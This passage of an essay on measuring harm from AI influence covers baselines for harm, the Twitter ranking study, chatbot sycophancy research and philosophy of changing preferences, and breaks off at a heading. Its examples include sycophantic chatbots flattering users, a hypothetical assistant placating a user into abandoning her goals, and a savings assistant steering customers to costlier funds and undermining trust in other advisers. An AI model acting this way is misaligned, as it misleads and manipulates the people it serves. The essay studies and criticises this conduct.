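The natural reply is to set the default to what the system ought to do. If a chatbot ought to confirm a cancellation when someone asks for one, the guilt trip causes a harm of 4 no matter how many apps use it.

However, a harm test was partly meant to show which kinds of influence are acceptable. Whoever writes the norm must already have decided that a chatbot should not use guilt to keep its customers. Someone who thinks guilt trips are acceptable will write a different norm and find no harm. The test can't settle this disagreement, because each side has built its answer into its norm.

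This is a serious objection to using the test to discover which tactics are wrong, but the test can still help establish whether a system that broke a norm harmed a particular person. One user may have decided to stay before the guilt trip began, so it did her no harm. Another may pay for a further year she doesn't want because of it. The law of negligence relies on a similar distinction. Carelessness alone isn't enough for a claim, since, as Richens and colleagues point out, the claim also requires proof of significant harm.

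The norm may also rest on something other than harm. For example, we might require the savings assistant to disclose every charge because customers have a right to know what they are paying for. We could then ask how much worse off customers are when it leaves a charge out, without assuming the answer. The reasoning is circular only if the norm comes from a judgement about harm.

### The ranking of posts on Twitter

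In early 2023, Twitter (now X) normally ranked posts by how likely each user was to engage with them, but users could switch to a feed with the newest posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The researchers recruited 806 American users that February. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

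Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a random order. They said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. These were some of the differences, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
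| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

These results are mixed on whether the ranking made people worse off. Readers felt angrier but also slightly happier, and overall they liked the selection a little more. The case against the ranking is stronger for political tweets, where it chose posts that people said they wanted less.

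If the default is what Twitter usually did, the engagement ranking caused no harm by definition. The feed with the newest posts first is a more informative default, and a realistic one because users could choose it. Comparing the two feeds isolates what the ranking added to people's own decisions about whom to follow, but it doesn't show how they would have felt without Twitter. Participants rated individual tweets in a survey, so the study doesn't show how either feed affects people who use it for months.

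Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she most wanted to see. This feed is closer to what a good adviser would have picked. Compared with the engagement ranking, it contained less anger and partisanship, and readers felt happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents, while tweets attacking those opponents stayed about as common. The analysis was exploratory, and the engagement ranking had supplied about half of the tweets to choose from. With a larger pool, the feed might have included more civil posts from opponents.

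The newest-first feed also depends partly on the engagement ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and may learn to write the kind of posts it rewards. If the ranking leads someone to follow 20 angry accounts, her newest-first feed will become angrier too. The measured difference between the two feeds may then shrink, even though she sees more anger in both. Milli and colleagues say that the long-term effects on content may therefore be larger than their estimates. They also note that other researchers have looked for lasting effects of ranking on users' beliefs and not found them.

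### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 chatbot models by counting how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They left out answers that took no clear position. On 3,027 requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was about 48 percentage points higher. (The paper's text says "48% higher", but its chart shows differences from the 39%.)

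They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. In an example that The Decoder quotes, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

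Even the least sycophantic model endorsed users far more often than people did. An average chatbot therefore looks excessively agreeable compared with people, even though it is normal for a chatbot. Comparing a chatbot with its previous version would reveal a sudden change, such as the 2025 ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for being too sycophantic, but not a tendency that earlier versions shared.

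The human comparison also has critics. In a letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng objects that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people talk to each other. People are often sycophantic too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral, and they found similar results using judgements from paid online workers.

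Meng's objection matters most if the baseline is meant to show what people typically do, since a friend might well have sided with the person who left the rubbish. It matters less if the baseline is meant to show what a neutral adviser should do. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues say they are measuring how common endorsement is, not defining ideal behaviour. But calling the endorsement "excessive" requires some view of how much would be appropriate.

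Their experiments compared two kinds of AI reply. In studies 2a and 2b, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In study 3, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. Participants rated themselves on seven-point scales:

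| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Study 2a | Study 2b | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality.

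In study 3, the sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so the study is good evidence that replacing an ordinary chatbot with a more critical one would make people more willing to repair their relationships. But every participant talked to one of the two models, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary chatbots make people less willing than they would have been without any advice. The observed gap of about half a point could arise, for example, if the sycophantic model lowered willingness from 5.0 to 4.5 and the critical one had no effect, or if the sycophantic model had no effect and the critical one raised willingness from 4.5 to 5.0.

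Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not compare affirming replies with neutral ones, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In study 3, they deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous conflicts, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have done little wrong.

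Another experiment shows how misleading an ordinary chatbot can be as a baseline. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they had to be even. The study measured how much their confidence changed under four conditions:

| Condition | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|
| Model instructed to confirm the person's guess | +9.5 |
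| Ordinary GPT model | +5.4 |
| Feedback that tended to disconfirm the guess | −20.6 |
| Random number sequences | −56.8 |

Confidence differed by only about four points between people who used the ordinary model and those whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test found the two conditions equivalent to within 11.3 points. But the instructed model raised confidence by about 30 points compared with disconfirming feedback, and by about 66 compared with random sequences. The ordinary model was already having much the same effect, so using it as the baseline could make sycophancy appear to barely affect confidence. The extra confidence was misplaced, since sycophantic feedback made people less likely to discover the rule.

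*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found something similar in how people rate chatbots. On a five-point scale for respect, users gave an objective version 3.66 and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary version did not differ significantly from either of the study's two sycophantic versions, although this doesn't prove users saw them as the same. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, competition could make the typical chatbot more sycophantic without any company intending to lower the standard. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct the problem, because developers train models partly on what users like.

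A better experiment would include a control condition as well as an ordinary chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one separately with a control condition, then tests whether their effects on polarisation differ. This design can detect whether the ordinary chatbot is already polarising people. With only the two chatbots, researchers might find no difference between them and wrongly conclude that neither has any effect.

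## Worse off than with the best possible advice?

Listing every fund with its charges would be a sensible rule for the bank's savings assistant, but the customer could still get poor advice. Suppose she owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 20% a year, and she isn't paying it off. No fund on the list is likely to earn that much. An adviser who knew about the debt and cared only about her would tell her to clear it first and put the remaining $7,000 in the cheaper fund.

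With the same returns and charges as before, and 2% interest on the ordinary account, this is how she would stand after a year:

| What she does with the $10,000 | Savings minus debt |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in the ordinary account | $6,600 |
| Buys the favoured fund | $6,850 |
| Buys the cheaper fund | $6,980 |
| Repays the card and buys the cheaper fund with the rest | $7,406 |

The assistant's recommendation left her $250 better off than no advice would have. On the ideal-adviser baseline, it harmed her by $556, mostly because the assistant never asked whether she had any debts.

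### What is an ideal adviser?

Philosophers introduced ideal advisers to explain what is good for a person, not to measure harm. People's actual desires are an unreliable guide to what is good for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Philosophers usually respond by asking what she would want if she knew more. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who relied on people acquainted with two options to judge between them.

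Peter Railton set out a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of her body, mind, history and circumstances. Something is good for A if this improved person, A+, would want A to want it, supposing A+ were about to be in A's actual position.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

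The test is based on what A+ wants for A because A+ may want quite different things for herself. She already knows everything, so she doesn't want to learn more, but she may well want A to. Railton admits that A+ might be unable to put her own wishes aside completely. He treats this as a measurement problem, since even asking people about their preferences can change them.

Michael Smith's paper *Internal Reasons* (1995) makes a related distinction, which Overton (1996) explains in a review. On the example model, you should do what your fully rational self would do, while on the advice model you should do what that self would advise you to do, given your actual psychology. Smith argues for the advice model with a case about squash (also discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ethics and the A Priori*). A player has lost badly and is so angry that all he wants is to hit his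 opponent. A calm person could safely walk over and shake hands, but the angry player might throw a punch if he tried that, so he would do better to leave the court. Similarly, if a customer sells whenever the market falls, an adviser shouldn't recommend a portfolio that only a calm investor could hold.

Smith also thinks that fully rational people would all arrive at the same desires. Overton thinks careful reasoning might leave some of a person's arbitrary desires unchanged. If Overton is right, every user of an AI system needs her own ideal adviser. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects part of his theory, his earlier answer to whether reason can criticise the things we want for their own sake.

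### Can one adviser compare every life?

Someone might ask a chatbot whether to leave a business career for the arts or join a religious order. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, points out that whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains. So the adviser has to compare lives that would turn her into different people.

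Rosati doubts that anyone could do this, and Norlin (1995) sets out her argument in a critical review. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is deciding which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change your tastes. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no stable personality on which to base a preference.

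Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), attacks the same idea by asking how the adviser could learn what each life is like. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by Gwern, reconstructs his argument as a choice between two methods. A "serial" adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But if she remembers being a banker in a large city, she can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never known anything else. An "amnesiac" adviser forgets each life before starting the next. She can experience village life as a lifelong villager does, but her verdicts from inside different lives may contradict each other, and she needs some further way to decide between them.

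These arguments show that full information is a much stranger idea than it sounds, but they don't rule out ideal advisers altogether. Gwern replies that an adviser can be useful without being infallible. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, and may not apply if it means everything the person is capable of knowing. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape both critics' objections. Railton's account also allows ties, so an adviser could say that two careers are equally good for someone and both better than a third.

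Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her adviser needs empathy, which the woman herself may lack. The adviser might then want her to be more tactful, but the woman may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want. If something is good for a person only when it connects with what she cares about, the adviser's wishes don't settle what is good for this woman.

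### Supplying the alternative or judging the outcome

An ideal adviser could supply either of two terms in the formula for harm in *Counterfactual harm*: the default action, ā, which is the baseline, or the utility function, U, which is used to compare outcomes. Railton's theory concerns U, since it is an account of what is good for a person. Someone could therefore accept the theory and still use silence as the baseline for judging a chatbot's reply.

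Suppose a chatbot tells Lonnie to drink milk, and he does. Without the chatbot he would have gone to bed without a drink, and an ideal adviser would have persuaded him to drink clear fluids. Let his own cravings score the milk 8, no drink 3 and the fluids 2. Lonnie-Plus scores them 2, 4 and 9. The harm of the chatbot's reply is then:

| | Judged by Lonnie's cravings | Judged by Lonnie-Plus |
|---|---|---|
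| Compared with silence | 0 | 2 |
| Compared with ideal advice | 0 | 7 |

If we measure how well off he is by his cravings, changing only the baseline makes no difference, because the milk satisfies them better than anything else would. So an ideal adviser who supplies the alternative but doesn't judge the result can miss the harm.

The objections from Rosati and Sobel mainly concern the standard for comparing options, and they matter most when the options are whole ways of living. Nobody has to experience several lives to see that paying off a credit card charging 20% interest is better than investing in a fund growing at 6%. The objections are much harder to avoid when judging a companion chatbot that shapes someone's friendships over several years.

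Philosophers also disagree about why the adviser's preferences should count. David Enoch compares idealising a person's desires to checking the batteries in a watch. This check makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. So Enoch suspects that those who idealise desires are assuming an independent fact about what is good. In his 2009 paper, Sobel replies with the example of someone tasting ice creams to find her favourite. Cleansing her palate between flavours gives her a better idea of what each is like, even though her liking still determines which is her favourite. For measuring harm, we can probably leave this dispute open, because a person's informed preferences can rank the outcomes on either view.

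### Small benefits that hide larger losses

The best reason for using this baseline is that an assistant can help someone a little while steering her away from something much better. The no-action baseline shows only the $250 gain. Comparing the advice with a default policy of listing every fund shows a harm of $130, but leaves out the larger loss from the card debt.

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, discusses Melinda Roberts's similar "Maximizing Account", on which an action harms a person if some other action open to the agent would have left her better off. Carlson shows its advantage with a game of darts. You are good enough to hit either of two boards. Board 1 pays $1,000, and a thin ring around it, which you can't hit reliably, pays $1,200. Board 2 pays $100. If you hit board 1, your dart would otherwise have landed in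 the ring. If you hit board 2, it would otherwise have missed everything.

The plain counterfactual account implies that hitting board 1 harms you and hitting board 2 benefits you, even though you have no reason to choose board 2. The Maximizing Account gives the sensible result, because board 1 is the best target you can choose. This matters for AI systems if designers want to use harm to guide a system's choices as well as to assess them afterwards. An assistant that avoided harm as the plain account defines it could aim for the $100.

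Comparison with the best advice also suits relationships in which one person relies on another's judgement. The law requires fiduciaries, such as trustees and many financial advisers, to act loyally and carefully in another person's interests. American rules long held brokers to a looser standard, which required only that a product be suitable for the customer. The expensive fund might well meet that standard, but a fiduciary who knew about a cheaper fund holding much the same shares would struggle to justify not mentioning it.

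But fiduciary standards don't require the best possible result. They generally judge advice by what the adviser knew, or should have found out, when giving it. A fiduciary should probably have asked about the credit card, but she has not failed in her duty just because another fund happened to do better.

### Too much harm

The Maximizing Account implies that a stranger who gives you $1,000 when she could have given you $2,000 has harmed you. Carlson finds this implausible. If we extend the account from actions to other events, winning second prize in a lottery is also a harm, because you could have won first prize. He adds that it seems arbitrary to say that only the best option avoids harm, rather than that only the worst option causes it. When someone could give a stranger nothing, $1,000 or $2,000, giving nothing is the only option that looks at all harmful.

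The objection is weaker for a fiduciary than for a generous stranger, because a fiduciary's client is entitled to more than a small improvement. It is strong for ordinary chatbots. On this baseline, a chatbot that suggests a good recipe for dinner harms the user if a better recipe exists. And since no advice can beat the best advice, even a chatbot that greatly improves someone's life would never count as benefiting her.

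The best advice may also be impossible to give. If "fully informed" includes knowing next year's share prices, the ideal adviser would tell the bank's customer to put everything into a share that was about to triple. She would finish the year with $30,000 in savings, or $26,400 after subtracting the card debt. By this standard, the assistant's recommendation harms her by $19,550 and even the advice to repay the card harms her by almost $19,000, but both figures mostly measure how unpredictable share prices are.

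She might also have ignored good advice. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that she would have repaid the card when told to, and that otherwise she would have left her money in the account. Then the actual recommendation has an expected harm of 0.3 × $556, or about $167, and an expected benefit of 0.7 × $250, or $175. On average, she did about $8 better with the assistant's biased advice than she would have with the excellent advice. An analyst who assumes that users always follow good advice will overestimate the harm.

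### When harm aversion makes no difference

The ideal-adviser baseline has an odd consequence for systems that give harm extra weight. The derivation below uses the definitions in *Counterfactual harm* but is not taken from the paper.

Keep the context x fixed. Let e stand for the background factors that determine how a user would respond to each action, such as her type in the sleep-aid example. Write u(a, e) for her utility if the system takes action a and her background factors are e. Suppose the ideal advice, a*, does at least as well as every available action for every possible e:

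u(a*, e) ≥ u(a, e)

Take a* as the default action. The expected harm of any action a is the average over e of max{0, u(a*, e) − u(a, e)}. The difference is never negative, so the maximum has no effect and we can drop it. Therefore:

E[h | a, x] = E[U | a*, x] − E[U | a, x]

Expected harm is just the amount by which the action's expected utility falls short of the ideal. Putting this into the harm-penalised utility, V = U − λh, gives

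E[V | a, x] = (1 + λ) E[U | a, x] − λ E[U | a*, x]

The last term is the same for every action. Multiplying the first term by 1 + λ scales the differences between actions but keeps their order, as long as λ is not negative. A harm-averse system therefore ranks actions exactly as one that only maximises expected utility does, however large λ is.

This can happen even with simple defaults, such as silence in the sleep-aid example, where the recommendation never leaves anyone better off.

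The result fails if the ideal advice is better only on average. Suppose a fitness chatbot can recommend walking, running or stretching. Half its users have weak knees, but neither they nor the chatbot can tell which half. Walking has the highest expected utility, though running is better for people with strong knees:

| Plan | Strong knees | Weak knees | Expected utility | Expected harm compared with walking |
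|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Running | 17 | 0 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Stretching | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Running scores only 1.5 points less than walking on average, but its expected harm is 5 points because the harm calculation doesn't subtract the 3.5 points of expected benefit to people with strong knees. A chatbot that simply maximises the expected score ranks running above stretching. A harm-averse chatbot scores running at 8.5 − 5λ and stretching at 8 − 2λ, so it prefers stretching once λ is above 1/6.

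Walking still ranks first at every positive λ, since it has the highest expected utility and no harm. So if the system can give the advice that serves as the default, harm aversion won't change its first choice. Harm aversion matters when the system has to choose among the other options, for example because the user has refused to walk.

Now suppose the adviser knows whose knees are strong. She recommends running to those people and walking to the rest, which gives an average utility of 13.5. Compared with her advice, the expected harm is 3.5 for walking, 5 for running and 5.5 for stretching. Each figure is again the shortfall in expected utility, and harm aversion doesn't change the order. A fully informed adviser always satisfies the condition in the derivation, because she can choose the best action for each user separately. Taking "fully informed" more literally therefore leaves less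 reason to measure harm separately from utility.

### The best advice from a real adviser

A natural compromise is to compare the system with the best advice a real adviser could have given with the information available at the time. This baseline excludes advice that relies on next year's share prices. It also restores a role for harm aversion, since such advice is usually best only on average, and it fits how people take advice. As *Good advice and rational action* (2000) argues against Smith's model, we have no access to what our fully rational selves would advise, and we take advice only from other people.

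The difficulty is deciding how good the real adviser is. If she is a typical professional, the baseline is another version of the default policy, and a profession with low standards will make bad advice look harmless. If she is the best in the world, most users could never have consulted her. An AI system may also know things that no human adviser does. For the savings assistant, I think the fairest comparison is with what the assistant itself could have said if it had tried to help the customer. It could have asked about debts and compared charges, but it could not have predicted share prices.

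### The best advice the user would have accepted

Another compromise limits the adviser to advice that the user would have followed. If the customer would refuse to use her savings to repay the card but would buy the cheaper fund, the comparison is with the cheaper fund, and the harm is $130. This fits Smith's advice model, in which good advice has to suit the person receiving it. The restriction may also rule out advice that would be good for her. Shemmer argues in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what we could reasonably want ourselves to desire if fully informed doesn't match what we intuitively count as part of our well-being.

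We would need to limit the adviser's methods as well as her message. An adviser concerned only for the customer's good might invent a story about bailiffs to frighten her into repaying the card. If the baseline allows that, an honest assistant could count as harmful because it didn't manipulate her. So we should compare the assistant's advice with the best honest advice, even if the best result achievable that way is somewhat worse.

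This baseline also rewards a system for making its users resist good advice. Suppose the assistant has spent months telling the customer that only fools repay debts early and that other advisers can't be trusted. She would now reject the best advice, so the measured harm of its next bad recommendation falls. To prevent this, we should ask what she would have accepted before the assistant began influencing her. That is fairly easy to imagine for a new customer, but if someone has relied on the same assistant for years, it may have influenced all of her recent thinking.

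## Whose preferences decide when the influence changes them?

The bank's customer wanted more money both before and after she spoke to the savings assistant, so the standard for judging its influence stayed the same. Drug trials also have a fixed standard, since a larger dose of aripiprazole may change a patient's symptoms but not the scale doctors use to score them. AI influence is harder to judge because it can change both how a person lives and what she thinks of living that way. The definitions from Richens and colleagues and from Beckers and colleagues don't account for this, since each compares outcomes using one fixed utility function.

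Suppose Nora leads a quiet life. She gardens, reads and sees a few old friends. Then a video app starts recommending clips to her, and within a year she spends most evenings on the feed, following feuds between people she has never met. She now finds her old life dull. Without the app, she would have gone on as before. Her two sets of preferences score the two lives out of 100:

| Scored by | Quiet life | Life on the feed | Effect of the feed |
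|---|---|---|---|
| Her old preferences | 70 | 30 | −40 |
| Her new preferences | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| The preferences she has in each life | 70 | 80 | +10 |

Every row uses the same baseline, which is no feed. Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened to Nora and what would have happened without the feed, and still disagree about whether the feed harmed her.

We could keep a single utility function by treating her preferences as part of the outcome. But as Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, this doesn't settle which preferences should count, so whoever writes the function still has to decide.

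### Changed tastes and changed values

Sometimes the standard by which a person judges her life only seems to change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes telling his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he didn't want to like it, because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. The reply is a joke because the brother presumably cares about enjoying his food, and he would enjoy broccoli once he liked it. If Nora has always wanted enjoyable evenings, and the feed has only changed which evenings she enjoys, then her new score is the right one for her new life.

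Pettigrew accepts this reasoning for tastes but not for everything people value. In his example, a woman called Aneri is choosing between working in conservation and joining the police. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her now. But she expects the job to make her value conformity much more. It's hard to name anything she values throughout, other than getting whatever she values at the time.

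The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, in a way that nothing else could, and also changes something fundamental about her, such as her core preferences. Becoming a parent is her standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love can transform people through steps that are not transformative on their own, such as a smile, a coffee and then a dinner. A feed or a companion chatbot could work the same way. If so, there might be no single message at which anyone could have asked Nora whether she agreed to the change.

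### Before the influence or after it?

Judging a system by people's original preferences has the advantage that the system can't improve its score by changing them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does, so it soothes her. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start. The assistant clearly failed her by the standard of what she originally wanted.

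However, old preferences can be bad. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of its user, Charlie, and keeps following them. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. A therapist who changed his mind might have harmed him, judged by his old preferences.

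Old preferences may also rest on ignorance. On Paul's view, Nora couldn't have known what life on the feed would be like, so her score of 30 was partly a guess. Critics reply that people can learn a lot from similar experiences and from what others tell them. But even with an ideal adviser's full information, a person's earlier and later preferences may still conflict. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a bachelor who wants to marry and then learns that he wouldn't want to be married once he was. He will give up his wish if it depends on his continuing to have it, but he may still want to marry if he thinks marriage is sacred. Similarly, Nora might have objected to a life spent on other people's feuds even if she had known how much she would enjoy it.

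One reason to use Nora's new preferences is that she has to live that life and now knows what it is like. Another is that people often judge their choices better in retrospect. But if we use the new preferences, a company could make almost any influence count as a benefit by making its users glad of it.

Being glad of a choice afterwards can be misleading even when nobody was manipulated. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. If she waits three months, her child won't face that risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't swap that child for any other. That doesn't mean she has no reason to wait.

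Another difficulty is that the later preferences depend on what happens. If Nora joins the feed, her actual preferences favour the feed. If the app leaves her alone, they favour the quiet life. By this test, whichever happens will turn out to have been better for her, so the app's designers couldn't have used it to decide what to do. The problem also occurs in reverse. Pettigrew's Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered, because the book would fall short of them. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it. By her later preferences, a writing assistant would harm her whether it encouraged or discouraged her.

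Some people wouldn't regard the later person as themselves. In a story by Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. From his point of view, the later man's satisfaction wouldn't make up for the loss.

### Judging each life by the preferences held in it

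Bykvist proposes scoring each life by the attitude the person would have towards it while living it, and then comparing the scores. On his view, the attitude she would have towards a life while living a different one is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. For Nora this means comparing 70 with 80, so the feed benefited her by 10 points.

He supports this with a case in which comparing preferences gives an absurd answer. Suppose a person would score lives A and B both at −20 if she led A, and both at 20 if she led B. She is indifferent between them whichever she leads. But she would detest living A and love living B, so B is surely better for her.

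Nora's gain of 10 is less secure than the other two results, because it comes from comparing scores from two different sets of preferences. If an 80 from the new Nora represents only as much satisfaction as a 68 from the old one, she has lost two points. The losses and gains of 40 each come from comparing two scores from the same set, so a change of scale would not affect their direction. Bykvist replies that we make similar comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. That seems right for large differences, but it gives us little confidence in a difference of 10 points.

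Pettigrew raises a different worry through the example of Aneri. He supposes that police work would suit her later values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones. If we score each life by the preferences she would have in it, she should join the police, however far her values would have to move. He thinks this gives too little weight to her present values. The worry is greater for AI influence, because an app could always score well on this test by making its users easy to please.

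Bykvist's 2007 theory also assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each life, whereas Nora changed partway through hers. He later applied the same idea to different periods of one life, and Moreno (2025) argues against that version in *Diachronic or Counterfactual*. A young man who loves grapes, but knows he will dislike them when he is old, probably doesn't mind whether he eats them then, so his youthful liking has no bearing on how his old age should go. But some attitudes are about other periods. If Nora, before she joined the feed, cared about how she would spend her evenings in ten years, then the feed frustrated something she wanted. Moreno sees no reason to ignore that frustrated desire, which the 10-point gain leaves out.

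Pettigrew's own answer is to combine the preferences. In the later *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes treating himself as a collective of different selves with different values. The value of a life is then a weighted average of the values those selves assign to it. He mentions a simple version in which every moment of a life gets equal weight. Suppose Nora's preferences change when she is 20 and she lives to 80. Her earlier self, with a quarter of the weight, scores her whole life at 30, and her later self scores it at 80, so the average is 67.5. The quiet life would have scored 70, which makes the feed slightly harmful.

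If her preferences had changed when she was 10, the average would have been 73.75, and the same feed would have benefited her. With equal weights, influence looks better the younger the user is, because there is less of her earlier life to count against it. This is troubling for anyone assessing apps for children. Giving extra weight to the earlier years would avoid the problem, but the main difficulty is then choosing the weights, which is the subject of the second part of Pettigrew's book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has also objected that Pettigrew's approach treats our future selves like other people.

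### What both sets of preferences endorse

We could avoid choosing between the old and new preferences by counting only the harms and benefits on which they agree. Suppose an AI tutor gets a pupil interested in physics. By her old preferences, her new life scores 60 and the life she would otherwise have had scores 50. By her new preferences, the scores are 90 and 40. Both sets favor the new life, so we can call the change a benefit without deciding which set matters more or how to compare them.

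This test gives no verdict for Nora, even though we wanted it for people like her. A rule from Carroll and colleagues would protect her from the feed. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every possible set of her preferences. But that includes preferences nobody would want to consult. In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He currently wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them. Doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies the rule, partly because of preferences that Bob doesn't have and doesn't want.

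The preferences a person would have in each of two lives can also agree on the life she would like less while living it. Bykvist describes someone who, in life A, feels neutral about A (0) and slightly dislikes the thought of B (−2). In life B, she likes B (6) but likes the thought of A even more (8). Both sets of preferences favour A, yet she would be happy with her life in B and only indifferent to her life in A. With three lives, a rule that follows such agreement can even imply that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, although her preferences within each life are consistent.

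### Preferences about one's own preferences

People sometimes want their preferences to change. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and has no time for frivolity, but he would like to be a bit more like his friend Gail, who enjoys both. If he spends more time with her, he probably will be. An AI companion that helped him enjoy frivolity would change his preferences in a direction he favours. Nora, by contrast, may never have wanted to become someone who loves the feed. Judging influence by whether people wanted their preferences to change in that way therefore separates some cases that the other tests treat alike. Pettigrew finds a version of this approach in work by Edna Ullmann-Margalit.

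These higher-order preferences can change as well. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that having a child may change what people want their preferences to be. Similarly, after a year on the feed, Nora may be pleased that she has become more excitable and find her old self boring. We would then have to choose between her earlier and later views about what to want. We could ask what she wants to want to want, but those preferences may change too, and Pettigrew warns that this could start an infinite regress.

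Pettigrew also questions why preferences about preferences should take priority. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish that she enjoyed Handel instead. She could resolve the conflict by learning to love Handel, or by deciding that the wish was snobbish and dropping it. For AI influence, it seems reasonable to give some weight to what a person wanted to become before the system influenced her, which is close to asking for her consent. But this standard would still count against a good teacher whose pupil had no wish to change.

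### An objective yardstick

All of these difficulties come from using preferences as the standard. If friendship, health and knowledge are good for Nora whatever she thinks of them, no feed can make them less good by changing her mind. We can then ask whether she sees her friends less and sleeps badly. On this account, Alice's assistant is also harmful, even after she has stopped worrying about her diet.

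The obvious objection is that someone has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. A company that did this would be judging its users' lives by standards they might reject. It also seems wrong that a life could be very good for a person who hates every part of it, so some philosophers add that she must endorse the good things in it. Bykvist shows that this can bring the original problem back. If two lives are equally worthwhile and her preferences break the tie, we again need to know which preferences count. Much AI influence may be of this kind, as when a chatbot steers someone towards music rather than sport.

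Some objectivists say that a change in values is really a change of opinion about what is valuable. Pettigrew sets out a version in which how much a person values something is her best estimate of its objective value. Nora's case would then depend on whether the feed had given her any good reason to revise her estimate. If it only held her attention until she stopped caring about anything else, her new scores wouldn't be much evidence of how well off she was. This view is helpful, but it assumes that there is a correct answer for her estimate to match.

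### Training a system when preferences can change

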